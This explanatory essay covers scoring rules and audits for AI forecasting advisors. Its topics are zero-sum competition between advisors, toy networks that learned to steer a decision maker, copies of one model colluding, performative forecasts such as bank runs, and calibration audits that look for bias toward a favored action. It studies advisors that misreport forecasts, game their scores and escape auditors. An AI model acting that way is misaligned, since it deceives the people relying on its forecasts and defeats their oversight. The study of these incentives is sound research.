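### Training small networks to compete

Hudson tested the scheme on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight possible actions and outcomes, and eight variables describing the situation. Another network, with random settings, determined the true probability of each outcome. A simulated decision maker with random preferences usually took the actions that looked best and occasionally took others.

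Hudson deliberately let the training account for how a forecast would change the decision, so a network could improve its score by steering the decision maker. One group of networks trained with an ordinary accuracy score. A second group competed against frozen copies of themselves that made identical forecasts. In a third group, each network made two forecasts that competed with each other. These differed slightly because *dropout* switched off different random parts of the network each time.

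The networks with the ordinary score became the most accurate about the actions the decision maker took, because they steered the decision maker toward predictable actions. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's utility leveled off early. Under both kinds of competition, accuracy across all actions kept improving and the decision maker's utility rose further.

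In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to steer the decision and compared three ways of correcting them. Competition between two different forecasts worked fastest and gave the decision maker the most utility. Competition against an identical copy worked about as well as no longer rewarding the network for its effect on the decision. Hudson suggests that small differences help because the more accurate forecast gains when the decision maker takes the action in question.

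The similarity between those last two methods makes the results less impressive. In this artificial world, the developer had built in the reward for steering and could just remove it. Competition would matter more for a model that learned to steer in some other way, such as by planning ahead to improve its score. These networks were far too simple to test that. None was a language model or a deployed advisor, and the action affected them only through their scores.

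### When the advisors know different things

Hudson's theorems require all the advisors to know the true chances. Suppose instead that A knows they are 0.50 for the wall and 0.25 for the barriers, while B believes they are 0.40 and 0.45. If A is honest, the city builds the wall, and A expects to gain 0.1² = 0.01 from B's error. If A reports 0.40 for the wall, the highest forecasts are 0.40 for the wall and 0.45 for the barriers, so the city builds the barriers and A expects to gain 0.2² = 0.04. A does best by steering the city to the option where B's forecast is furthest from the truth. The city never scores A's lie about the wall, because it doesn't build the wall.

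Honest mistakes can also mislead the city, because it acts on the most favorable forecast. If B sincerely gave the barriers a chance of 0.55, the city would build them no matter how low A's forecast was.

Hudson tried to extend the scheme to advisors with private information and came to believe that there is probably no solution without unrealistic assumptions. Using two copies of one model avoids the problem, since they have the same information. In the toy experiments, the scheme still worked when dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network, made the two forecasts differ. But dropout causes milder disagreement than private information would, as when only one advisor has seen the survey of the riverbank.

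Caspar Oesterheld, who helped devise the share scheme, has questioned whether zero-sum scoring is worth the trouble. He suggests splitting the work between two advisors instead. One recommends an action and is paid in proportion to the city's result. The other forecasts what will happen if the city follows the recommendation, and earns an ordinary proper score. This gives the city a good recommendation and an honest forecast even if the two advisors know different things.

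Hudson replied that zero-sum scoring doesn't require anyone to express the city's goals as a formula. If an AI system could safely maximize such a formula, there would be less need for forecasts. Oesterheld answered that the city only has to rate the one result that actually occurs, which doesn't take a formula. Hudson's scheme requires people to compare whole sets of probabilities, which is harder and might reward advisors for finding options whose forecasts merely look good. Hudson still thinks it is safer for a person to choose after seeing the forecasts. Oesterheld believes that, with a suitable score, a single advisor's forecasts could support that kind of choice too.

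He does see one advantage in zero-sum scoring, which he considers minor. It works for a decision maker that doesn't rank options by their average value. For example, a city might reject any option with more than a 1% chance of destroying the market.

For the flood city, Oesterheld's division of labor seems better if the city can measure its result well, because two advisors will rarely know exactly the same things. It also protects the forecast from an outside stake if the city commits to the recommendation before asking for the forecast. An outside stake can still distort the recommendation, so the advisor that makes it needs a share of the result large enough to outweigh that stake. If the city can record floods but can't put a value on everything it cares about, Hudson's scheme has the advantage.

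### Choosing which outcomes to ask about

So far, the city has decided which outcomes the advisors must forecast. Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, show how a poor choice of outcomes can lead to a bad decision even when every forecast is honest. In their example, a company is considering new software:

| Outcome | Value to the company | Old software | New software |
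|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 5% | 45% |
| Meets target | 9 | 65% | 30% |
| Minor failure | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| Major failure | 0 | 5% | 20% |

If the company asks only about success and failure, the new software looks better, with a 75% chance of success against 70% for the old software. But most of the new software's failures would be major, and its average value is lower, at 7.45 against 7.60. An advisor that wanted to sell the new software could benefit from the coarser question without stating a false probability.

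Asking about every possible detail would overwhelm the company, so it needs a short list of outcomes that leaves out nothing important. Hudson and colleagues prove that no score can reliably get one advisor to give such a list. Sometimes the shortest list is enough, and in those cases it must earn the best score. But an advisor could then give the shortest list every time, and the company couldn't tell when the advisor was hiding something.

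With two advisors, the company can have one check the other's list of possible outcomes. Advisor A proposes the list, and advisor B may split any outcome on it into finer ones. B loses a little for each addition but wins a large payment from A if the added detail changes the company's decision. In equilibrium, A gives the shortest list for which no further detail would change the decision, and B adds nothing. The company can combine this scheme with zero-sum scoring to get honest forecasts as well.

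In this paper's experiments with real language models, Claude Opus 5 proposed tests to help a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, decide which of two programs was better without seeing their code. When the researchers asked for tests without further instructions, Opus proposed nearly 14 on average. When they pressed it to be brief, it proposed just under two, but these were less useful to Sonnet. Prompts that described the competition and told Opus to maximize its score led to more accurate judgments with fewer tests than the ordinary prompts did. The experiment included only the first move of the game, so no opponent challenged the proposed tests. The researchers also trained eight open models with the competitive reward. Six learned to propose fewer tests, and the accuracy of the judgments fell significantly for only one model.

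Hudson and colleagues assume that the advisors are "only interested in a reward" that the decision maker provides. The three researchers work at Principled Agents, a nonprofit Hudson founded to study which goals powerful AI systems could safely pursue. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) covers one topic on its agenda, systems that accept changes to their goals.

### When both advisors favor the same action

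Now suppose each advisor has a stake in the barriers, gaining 1 if the city builds them. Hudson's theorems don't cover this case, so the figures below are calculations for two imagined advisors. The city multiplies the quadratic score by 100. The true chances are 0.50 for the wall and 0.42 for the barriers. The totals include the stake.

| Reports | City builds | A's expected total | B's expected total |
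|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | Wall | 0 | 0 |
| A says just over 0.50 for the barriers, B is honest | Barriers | 0.36 | 1.64 |
| Both say 0.41 for the wall | Barriers | 1 | 1 |
| A is honest, B says 0.41 for the wall | Wall | 0.81 | −0.81 |

In the second row, A overstates the barriers by 0.08 and loses 100 × 0.08² = 0.64 to B, but gains 1 from the sale. B gains from both the sale and A's error, so it has no reason to interfere. In general, if A has to overstate the barriers by d, it gains by lying whenever kd² is less than the stake b. Here, A gains by lying when the gap between the two options is less than 0.10, the same range as for a single advisor facing a known threshold.

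The third row is worse for the city. Both advisors understate the wall and give an honest forecast for the barriers. The city builds the barriers, the two scores are equal, and each advisor collects its stake without a scoring penalty. Either could expose the other by telling the truth about the wall, but it would gain only 0.81 and lose its stake of 1. An auditor who checked the scored forecasts would find nothing wrong, because the false forecasts are about the wall, which the city never builds, so they are never scored.

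Competition therefore removes the preference that scoring creates, but not any preference the advisors already had. Subtracting B's score from A's cancels the benefit of an easy question because both scores include it, but the profit on the barriers remains because it was never part of the scores. Boutilier's compensation rule would still work if the city knew each advisor's stake.

Replacing B with an advisor that has no stake in the decision would also help. This advisor would gain 0.81 by telling the truth about the wall and lose nothing, so the arrangement in the third row would break down. A could still overstate the barriers, but its scored forecasts would then be too high, and an auditor could detect that over many decisions.

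### Copies of one model and other colluders

Hudson's theorems require the advisors to know the same facts, and two copies of one model come closest to this. Copies are also the most likely to share a preference, because they had the same training. Advisors from different developers are less likely to share a preference, but they will know different things and may still make similar mistakes.

A single company might also run both copies. Each copy gains what the other loses, so the company's total income from the scores is always zero. It could have one copy overstate the barriers by any amount without losing money. Multiplying the scores by a larger number would not help, because the payments would still cancel out.

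The copies may not need instructions from the company. Two copies that always give the same report each earn zero, whether or not the report is true. A copy gains from honesty only if it treats the other's report as fixed. Hudson's training procedure ensured this by holding one forecast constant while adjusting the network to improve the other. A more capable model might instead expect its copy to reason exactly as it does. It would then expect to earn zero whatever it reported, so even a tiny preference for the barriers could determine its report.

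Advisors can also collude just to increase their payments. *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (Chun and Shachter, 2012) shows that ordinary proper scores reward this whenever the advisors disagree. Suppose one advisor believes the chance of a flood is 0.2 and another believes it is 0.8. If each is paid 1 minus the Brier penalty, their honest reports earn 1.32 in total, whether or not the river floods. If both report 0.5, they earn 1.50, a guaranteed gain of 0.18 that they can share. The city then loses the information in both forecasts.

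Zero-sum scoring prevents this collusion when there are only two advisors, because their total is always zero. With a third advisor, the same pair can collude to gain 0.09, and the third advisor loses that amount. Chun and Shachter prove that any group of two or more advisors can gain this way if its members disagree and at least one advisor is outside the group. They trace the idea of scoring each forecaster relative to the average to a 2004 paper by Kilgour and Gerchak, whose formula differs from Hudson's only by a constant factor.

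Other payment formulas resist this kind of collusion better. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (2021) presents strictly proper payments under which no group of experts can guarantee itself a larger total by misreporting. Experts could still collude to raise their expected payments, according to *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (2024), which offers two mechanisms that prevent this too. These formulas only address collusion for higher scores, so if both advisors profit from the barriers, they would still have a reason to mislead the city.

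## Forecasts that change the outcome they predict

In most of the examples so far, the advisor could change events only by changing the city's decision. A published forecast can also influence the public directly. If a trusted AI system announces that a bank is likely to suffer a run, depositors may cause one by rushing to withdraw their money. With such a performative prediction, a proper score no longer makes honesty the advisor's best strategy, even if the advisor has no stake in the outcome. There may also be several honest forecasts with very different consequences, or no honest forecast at all.

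### Three honest forecasts of one bank run

Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI system publishes the probability p of a run on a certain bank. Readers react, and the actual probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The part after the first p is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so these three forecasts are fixed points, meaning each is correct once people have read it. The table shows the results of these and some other forecasts if the newspaper pays 1 minus the Brier penalty.

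| Published forecast | Actual chance of a run | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.919 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.910 |
| 50% | 47.6% | 0.750 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.760 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.910 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.946 |

An advisor that cares only about its score says that a run is certain. The forecast is false, and it makes a run more likely than any honest forecast would.

The problem is much older than AI. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) traces it to a debate that Morgenstern opened in 1928 by arguing that no one can predict social events in public. In 1954 Simon, and separately Grunberg and Modigliani, replied with proofs that a correct public forecast can exist if people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast. The name "performative prediction" dates from 2020, when Perdomo and colleagues studied machine-learning models that alter the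 data they are meant to predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that the name comes from the philosophy of language, where a "performative utterance" such as "I promise" does something instead of describing something.

### Why the best-paid forecast is usually false

The expected payment in the table is

1 − (p − f(p))² − f(p)(1 − f(p)).

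The first deduction is for error, and the second is for how unpredictable the event is. Suppose the advisor raises its forecast from the honest 0.90 to 0.91. The actual chance of a run rises to about 0.906, so the deduction for error is about 0.00001. But the run is now slightly easier to predict, so the second deduction shrinks by 0.005.

The same thing happens near almost any fixed point. The penalty for a false forecast grows with the square of the error, while the gain from making the event more predictable grows in proportion to the error, so a small lie that makes the event more predictable raises the expected score. The exceptions are when a small change in the forecast has no effect on the outcome, or when the fixed point lies exactly where honest forecasts score lowest, which is 0.5 under the quadratic rule. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that these exceptions have probability zero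 if readers' reactions vary randomly in a reasonably smooth way. The forecast with the highest expected score can therefore be false even when there is only one fixed point and readers' reactions dampen the effect of any error.

They also prove a limit on how false it can be:

error ≤ influence × slope / curvature.

- *Influence* is how much the actual probability changes for each unit of change in the forecast.
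- *Slope* is how quickly an honest advisor's expected score changes as the event becomes more or less likely. It measures the reward for making the event more predictable.
- *Curvature* is how sharply the scoring rule penalizes a false report.

For a yes-or-no event under the quadratic rule, the slope divided by the curvature is the forecast's distance from 0.5. If the influence is 0.2, the error is therefore at most 0.1. Under the logarithmic rule, the limit is about 0.045. In simulations with yes-or-no events, the worst cases reached the limits for both rules when the influence was 0.5 or less. With five possible outcomes and randomly generated reactions, the average error under the quadratic rule was 0.10, measured as the straight-line distance between the two sets of probabilities.

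For a yes-or-no event, the newspaper can make the error as small as it likes by choosing a rule whose slope is always small compared with its curvature. A rule built on the exponential curve e^(Kp) works, because its slope divided by its curvature is 1/K. If the influence is at most 0.5, setting K to 50 keeps the error below 0.01. But a small misreport near a probability of 2/3 then lowers the advisor's expected score about 4,000 times as much as the same misreport near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues show that every rule with such a strong guarantee is similarly uneven. A model trained on such a rule might learn to forecast well only where mistakes are heavily penalized.

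With three or more outcomes, even an uneven rule is not enough. Suppose the bank may survive, fail or be taken over by a rival. The honest advisor's expected score is now a surface above a triangle of possible forecasts, with contour lines like those on a map. Unlike with two outcomes, the advisor can move its forecast sideways along a contour, perhaps by raising the probability of a takeover and lowering that of failure. Readers may then react in a way that moves the actual probabilities uphill, toward higher expected scores. To deter this, the contours would have to bend sharply everywhere, and a long contour can't do that. Some error therefore remains possible under any proper rule, and when the advisor's influence is small, that error is at least proportional to the influence.

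### Training that leads to fixed points

These incentives apply to an advisor that compares what would happen after each possible forecast. Some common training methods don't make that comparison. In *repeated risk minimization*, the developer publishes a forecast, records what happens, and retrains the model to predict those outcomes as if they did not depend on the forecast. Under a strictly proper score, each new forecast equals the actual probability that followed the previous one. Forecasts that start at 50% fall to 47.6%, then 44.6%, and eventually 10%, while those that start at 70% rise to 71.8% and eventually 90%.

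The result is honest, but it depends on where training started. Oesterheld and colleagues obtain similar results for gradient descent (repeated small adjustments), for methods that learn from a long series of outcomes, and for prediction markets in which no trader has much weight. Retraining is sure to converge if the influence is always below 1, but otherwise it may not. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026), which is about detecting such effects, cites earlier work in which careless retraining made models worse. In one case, people relied too heavily on a model's predictions, and the model gave more false alarms after training on the results.

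Most forecasting models learn from past events, which their own forecasts could not have affected. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein point out that such training can't distinguish a model that ignores its influence from one that would exploit it, because both fit the past equally well. They prefer the first kind, which they call "consequence-blind", but know of no way to make training more likely to produce it. One partial remedy is to score only forecasts that nobody reads.

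*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* proposes to train a model on a fixed dataset and never let the consequences of a published forecast affect it. Bengio and colleagues prove that this is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, assuming that such predictors are rare to begin with and that training doesn't favor them by accident. They set requirements for the important step of separating facts from records of what people have claimed, but don't give an algorithm for it.

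No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have observed a trained language-model forecaster choosing forecasts for their effect on the outcome. Hudson's small networks learned to steer a decision maker, but only because training rewarded it. *Joint Scoring Rules* suggests that a model might also start steering outcomes if it learns to search for the forecast with the best expected score, or if it applies lessons from historical data in an unintended way once it can influence events.

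There is also little evidence about how much influence language models' forecasts have. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found no sign that human forecasts on an elite forecasting platform had shifted towards those of language models, beyond what better information would explain. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect. These forecasters may also be unusually independent, so depositors who read a warning about their bank could react very differently.

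### Penalties for misreporting

The newspaper might try to keep its scoring rule and punish false forecasts separately. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) analyzes the use of audits to do this. In the model, the probability of an event drifts from its original value towards the forecast. With a drift of 0.5, the final probability is halfway between the two. The advisor receives a quadratic score, minus a penalty c if an audit catches it misreporting. The chance of being caught is q/2 times the squared difference between the forecast and the original probability.

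Suppose the original probability is 0.7 and q is 2. If the advisor raises its forecast by d, its expected score rises by 0.2d, because the event becomes more predictable. Its expected penalty is cd². The advisor therefore maximizes its expected score minus the penalty by choosing d = 0.1/c.

| Penalty c | Best forecast | Actual probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
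| 10 | 0.71 | 0.705 |

A larger penalty brings the forecast closer to 0.7, but no finite penalty makes the advisor report exactly 0.7, because 0.2d is greater than cd² for a small enough lie. Chan proves that the same is true of every strictly proper rule in this model, unless the original probability is 0, 0.5 or 1.

Chan's solution is to stop scoring accuracy. The newspaper pays a fixed fee and keeps the audit, so the report affects only the advisor's expected penalty, which is lowest when the advisor reports 0.7. A human expert might accept such a contract for the salary.

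This works in the model because the chance of being caught depends on the true probability, as if the auditor could recognize an error. A real auditor who knew that probability would not need the forecast. If the auditor wrongly believed the probability was 0.75, the advisor would do best to report 0.75. Chan acknowledges that a false forecast may look as plausible as a true one, and that it is unclear how to penalize an AI system. A fixed fee also gives the advisor no reason to investigate anything the auditor won't check.

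The audit also measures honesty against the probability before anyone has read the forecast. In the drift model this makes no difference, because a forecast of 0.7 leaves the probability at 0.7. But Chan also considers events that become less certain after a confident forecast, as when a candidate's supporters stay home because victory seems assured. In that model, a forecast of 0.9 that was correct beforehand lowers the probability to 0.64. The audit would still reward the advisor for forecasting 0.9, even though that forecast is wrong once people have read it.

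### Conditioning on what carries the influence

Sometimes no single forecast can be correct. *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, 2026) gives an example in which an event has an 80% chance if nobody intervenes and a 25% chance if somebody does. Suppose the event is a disease outbreak, and the government imposes a lockdown if the forecast is above 50%. Any forecast above 50% reduces the chance to 25%, and any other forecast leaves it at 80%. The 1954 proofs that a correct forecast exists don't apply here, because the government's response changes abruptly at 50%.

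In an October 2025 paper, Boeken and colleagues propose asking for a separate forecast for each possible value of the variable through which the forecast affects the outcome, which here is the government's decision. The advisor can say "80% without a lockdown and 25% with one", and both numbers remain correct whatever the government does. This makes the target *forecast-invariant*. Forecasts conditional on the city's choice between a wall and barriers are a special case.

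The forecast must affect the outcome only through the information in the condition. Nothing else may affect both that information and the outcome, as the state of the riverbank did in the earlier example. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if the city knows only which things can influence which others, these two requirements are together necessary and sufficient to guarantee that a correct forecast exists.

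Real forecasts often influence outcomes in more than one way. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a bank that predicts whether borrowers will default. A prediction of high risk leads to a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank could deal with this by forecasting default at each interest rate. But customers may also change their payment habits to get a better prediction, and conditioning on the interest rate doesn't remove that effect. In the bank-run example, the forecast affects the outcome by changing what thousands of depositors do. A forecast conditional on how much they withdraw would be easy to make but nearly useless.

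Separation makes an honest forecast possible, but the advisor can still score better with a false one. In the example of the wall and the barriers, the advisor steered the city with a false forecast for the rejected option. Boeken shows that the scored forecast can be false too. Suppose an event has a 0.5 chance of happening under one action and a 0.25 chance under the other. Honest forecasts lead to the first action and give the advisor an expected Brier penalty of 0.25. If forecasts of 0.4 for both would lead to the second action, the expected penalty falls to 0.21, although the scored forecast is off by 0.15. The paper proves that an ordinary scoring rule can't rule this out if it scores honest forecasts of some events better than honest forecasts of others.

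One of the paper's two solutions is the payment described earlier, a share of the decision maker's result plus a small proper score. It requires separation and a decision maker that always takes the action that looks best given the forecasts. The decision maker must also know the smallest possible difference in value between any two actions and keep the added score below that difference.

The other solution removes the reward for predictability. The decision maker estimates the part of the Brier penalty that comes from unpredictability and subtracts it. Suppose a regulator publishes a forecast of 0.10 for each of 50 similar banks, and six of them suffer runs, a frequency of 0.12. The estimated penalty is

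(0.12 − 0.10)² − (0.12 × 0.88)/49 ≈ −0.002.

The second term corrects for chance variation in the frequency and sometimes makes the penalty negative. On average, the penalty equals the true squared error. In the newspaper example, the average penalty would be zero for forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90%, and 0.003 for a forecast of 100%. The advisor would therefore no longer gain by announcing that a run is certain.

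This method doesn't require separation, but a correct forecast must exist, and the decision maker needs at least two independent outcomes for every action it takes. A run on a single bank provides only one outcome, and fifty banks might not provide independent outcomes, because a run on one can start a run on another.

### An honest forecast can still do harm

An advisor that gives only honest forecasts still has to choose between 10% and 90%. Under the quadratic score it earns 0.91 either way, so even a slight stake in the outcome could determine which forecast it gives. A company that had bet against the bank's shares could have its advisor publish 90%. An auditor who checked many such forecasts would find that runs followed 90% of them and would judge the advisor perfectly calibrated.

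The exponential rule doesn't solve this problem, because it rewards high probabilities most, so the advisor would report close to 90%. If the newspaper reversed the rule to reward low probabilities, the advisor would report close to 10%. Even a rule that produces nearly honest forecasts can therefore favor one outcome over another, and whoever chooses the rule should know which outcome it favors.

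A dishonest forecast may have better consequences than an honest one. If the newspaper adds a bonus of 0.05 to the quadratic payment whenever there is no run, the advisor does best by forecasting about 3%, and the actual chance of a run is about 8%. That is safer for depositors than any of the honest forecasts, but readers can no longer take the number at face value. Sometimes the decision maker wants the forecast to prove wrong. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that predict which students may not graduate in order to help them. If the help works, the forecast will look too pessimistic.

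Heitzig proposes having the advisor report a range, using a rule set in advance, so that it can't choose between honest forecasts. In the simplest version, the range runs from the probability if the advisor says nothing to the fixed point that repeated forecasting would reach from there. If the chance of a run without a forecast was 30%, the advisor would report "10% to 30%", and if it was 65%, "65% to 90%". This version assumes that higher forecasts never make a run less likely, and that readers react to a range no more strongly than they would to some single number within it. Another version covers every fixed point, but here its range would be 10% to 90%, which is too wide to be of much use to depositors.

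Neither version depends on which outcome is better. If the newspaper needs a single number, it could instead choose the self-consistent forecast with the lowest predicted probability of harm, a suggestion Heitzig attributes to Bengio and colleagues. For this bank, that would be 10%.

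## Auditing calibration for bias toward the favored action

The payment schemes described so far work only if the advisor responds to payment as the theory predicts. The city can check this by comparing past forecasts with what the river did. An ordinary calibration check isn't enough, because forecasts can match the observed frequencies overall and still be biased toward the advisor's favored action. The city should compare the errors on evenings when a forecast could bring about that action with the errors on other evenings. This takes hundreds of outcomes if the bias is small, and it can't detect an advisor that steers the city by holding back information.

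### What to record before the outcome is known

The favored action is *in play* if the forecast could decide whether the city takes it. Suppose the market never opens on Sundays. The city still asks for a forecast every Saturday evening, but no answer can close a market that is already closed. If the advisor knows this, an interest in closing the market gives it no reason to exaggerate on Saturdays. The audit then has five steps:

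1. Before deciding, the city logs the forecast, the exact question, the time and the version of the model. It logs every answer, including any that officials disliked and asked for again.
2. At the same time, it records the threshold, the action the advisor favors, and whether that action is in play.
3. It records what it did and later what happened, using a gauge or another source that the advisor can't influence.
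4. It subtracts the outcome (1 for a flood, 0 for a dry day) from the forecast. If a low forecast would bring about the favored action, it reverses the sign. The result is the *signed error*, and a positive average means that the forecasts lean toward the favored action.
5. It compares the average signed error when the action was in play with the average when it was not.

The city has to name the favored action before it sees any outcomes. Otherwise an auditor could find an action that the errors happen to favor and conclude that the advisor wanted it.

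A log of the advisor's calculations can help locate a bias. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) make a language model start from a base probability, then give each consideration a number that multiplies the odds. A base probability of 0.50 means odds of 1. If wet soil multiplies the odds by 1.22, the probability rises to 0.55. If reports from upstream then multiply the odds by 1.23, it rises to 0.60. An auditor could check whether upstream reports raise the forecast mainly on evenings when it would otherwise fall just short of 0.60. The method also made GPT-5.4's forecasts more accurate on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, improving its Brier score from 0.134 to 0.123. But the multipliers are still the model's own judgments, so they can be biased too.

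### Errors that cancel out

Suppose the same advisor also forecasts floods at a riverside car park, which the city closes when the forecast reaches 0.65. The advisor's developer owns a share in the car park, so here the advisor favors keeping it open. The table shows what happens on evenings when the advisor reports 0.60.

| Site | Favored action | Forecast | Floods that followed | Average signed error |
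|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | Close | 0.60 | 53% | +0.07 |
| Car park | Stay open | 0.60 | 67% | +0.07 |

If the two sites contribute the same number of forecasts, floods follow 60% of them overall, which is perfect calibration. Yet the city wrongly closed the market and wrongly opened the car park. The forecast errors at the two sites have opposite directions, so they cancel in an ordinary calibration check. If the auditor instead counts an error as positive when it pushes the city toward the favored action, the errors add up.

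The comparison with Saturdays helps separate the effect of the advisor's stake from ordinary error. Suppose the advisor's average signed error for the market is 0.06 when closing is an option and 0.02 on Saturdays. The 0.02 could come from a habit of overestimating rain, but the other 0.04 appears only when the advisor has something to gain. The city should look at both averages, because an advisor whose training made it exaggerate floods every evening would show no difference between them. The evenings should also be otherwise alike. If a dam upstream holds back more water at weekends and the advisor doesn't know, its errors on Saturdays will differ for a reason unrelated to its stake.

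### An audit of stock analysts

Financial researchers have made a similar comparison with human advisors. The investment bank that manages a company's first sale of shares to the public, called the *underwriter*, also employs analysts who advise investors whether to buy those shares. A favorable recommendation can win the bank more business from the company. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) covers 214 "buy" recommendations on companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. Over the following year, shares recommended by the underwriter's own analysts returned 5.3 percentage points less than shares of similar-sized companies, while shares recommended by other analysts returned 13.1 points more.

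For 12 of the 14 main banks, recommendations did better when the company was not the bank's client, which suggests that the underwriters' results were not just due to worse analysts. If being a client made no difference, at least 12 of the 14 banks would show this pattern less than 1% of the time. Michaely and Womack also mention two explanations in which the analysts believed what they wrote. A company may choose the underwriter that values it most highly, and analysts who worked on the sale may have become attached to the company.

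In *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007) tested whether analysts' optimism was sincere by comparing their stock recommendations with their earnings forecasts. An analyst who was sincerely too optimistic about a company should also overestimate its earnings. Analysts whose employers had underwritten the company's shares gave recommendations above the consensus 69% of the time, compared with 54% for other analysts. Yet their earnings forecasts were more pessimistic than other analysts', which suggests that they slanted their recommendations deliberately. A low earnings forecast can also please the client company, which looks good when it beats the forecast.

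The city should therefore audit whatever it acts on. If officials follow the advisor's recommendation to close, checking only the probability given with it could miss the bias. For each kind of statement, the auditor also has to work out which direction of error would serve the advisor.

In a 2003 settlement, US regulators imposed penalties on twelve banks and required them to separate research from investment banking. *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Larocque, 2017) describes a study that found the bias then fell by as much as 81% at those banks. It stayed strong at the others, although new industry rules were also meant to limit such conflicts. The remaining bias at the twelve banks came only from analysts who had worked there before the settlement.

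### How many outcomes an audit needs

Michaely and Womack could detect the difference with 214 recommendations because it was so large. A bias of a few percentage points takes many more forecasts to detect.

Auditors have to accept some risk of mistakes in both directions. A common choice is a test that wrongly flags an unbiased advisor 5% of the time and detects a biased one 80% of the time. The second figure is the test's *power*. The number of outcomes needed is about

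n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the probability of a flood and d is the bias. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For probabilities near 0.5, p(1 − p) is about 0.25, which gives these numbers:

| Bias | Outcomes needed to find it in one group | Outcomes needed in each group to compare two |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4,900 | 9,800 |
| 5 points | 784 | 1,568 |
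| 7 points | 400 | 800 |
| 10 points | 196 | 392 |

Comparing two groups of equal size takes twice as many outcomes in each as testing one group alone, because chance affects both averages. If the groups differ in size, the precision of the comparison depends mostly on the smaller one. With six market evenings for every Saturday, the city would need 229 Saturdays to detect a difference of 10 points, which would take more than four years.

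If the flood advisor exaggerates by 7 points, the test detects it only about 50% of the time with 200 evenings, compared with 80% with 400. An auditor who named the favored action in advance can test only for errors in that direction, which reduces the number of outcomes needed to detect a 5-point bias from 784 to about 618. The auditor should also fix the number of outcomes in advance, because checking every month and stopping at the first bad result would flag honest advisors much more than 5% of the time.

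An advisor that answers many kinds of question can quickly supply enough outcomes for an audit. Cao and colleagues tested two of their models on 831 questions that resolved within two months. But the outcomes must be largely independent. Ten markets on one river tend to flood together, so ten forecasts for the same evening may provide little more evidence than one. Forecasts for successive evenings are less of a problem, because an honest advisor already knows yesterday's outcome when it makes today's forecast.

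Small samples can also make honest advisors look miscalibrated. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) gives the example of a forecaster who truthfully puts the chance of rain at either 80% or 20% each day. After one day, the forecast is at least 20 points away from the outcome whether or not it rains, so a test that allowed a gap of only 10 points would fail this forecaster.

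Large biases are easy to find in large data sets. The property website Redfin labels a home "hot" if it estimates at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. Guo and Shmaya (2021), in *Costly miscalibration*, followed 2,150 of these homes in and around Chicago and found that only 53.1% had an accepted offer in that time, a gap too large to be due to chance. But they had no comparison group of homes whose sale didn't matter to Redfin, so the result doesn't show whether Redfin's commercial interest caused the error.

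A bias is much harder to find if it appears only near the threshold. The flood advisor with a stake of 1 and a score weight of 100 reports 0.60 whenever it believes the probability is between 0.50 and 0.60. If all beliefs are equally common, this affects a tenth of evenings and raises the average error by only half a point. The city would do better to examine the forecasts of 0.60 separately, since those are about 5 points too high. Even so, collecting 784 of them would take more than twenty years.

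### Forecasts that cluster at the threshold

The city could detect the same advisor much sooner by looking at which forecasts it gives. An honest advisor would give a forecast between 0.50 and 0.60 on about 10 of every 100 evenings, but this one would never do so and would report exactly 0.60 on about 10 evenings instead. After 100 evenings, chance could hardly explain the lack of forecasts in that range. The test only requires counting forecasts, so it works even when nobody will know the outcomes for years. Economists use the same idea to find taxpayers who adjust their reported income to stay just under a tax threshold.

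Real advisors are unlikely to leave such a clean gap, so the auditor should compare two narrow bands of equal width, such as 0.55–0.59 and 0.60–0.64. If flood risks vary smoothly from evening to evening, each band should contain about half of the forecasts in the two bands. Suppose the advisor moves a fifth of the lower band's forecasts across the threshold, changing the split from 50–50 to 40–60. The auditor needs about 196 forecasts across the two bands to detect this with 80% power. If the advisor moves two fifths, about 49 forecasts are enough.

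An excess just past the threshold may have an innocent cause:

| Innocent cause | How to check |
|---|---|
| The advisor prefers round numbers. | Look for similar clusters at 0.40 and 0.70. |
| The advisor knows the threshold and uses 0.60 to mean "close". | See whether it does the same for decisions in which it has no stake. |
| Officials ask again when the forecast falls just short. | Count every answer in the log, including the ones they discarded. |
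| The evidence comes in steps, such as official flood warnings. | Look for the same cluster on Saturdays, when closing is not in play. |
| Risks just above 0.60 are more common than risks just below. | Count forecasts in more bands and see whether the numbers rise gradually. |

The city could also move its threshold to 0.57. A cluster caused by rounding would stay at 0.60, while one caused by the advisor's stake in the decision would move to the new threshold. Extra research on close cases could also leave fewer forecasts near 0.60, but honest research should move some of them down as well as up.

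Enough outcomes can help distinguish these explanations. If the advisor rounds both 0.58 and 0.62 to 0.60, floods should still follow about 60% of those forecasts. If it raises every estimate between 0.50 and 0.60 to 0.60, floods will follow only about 55%.

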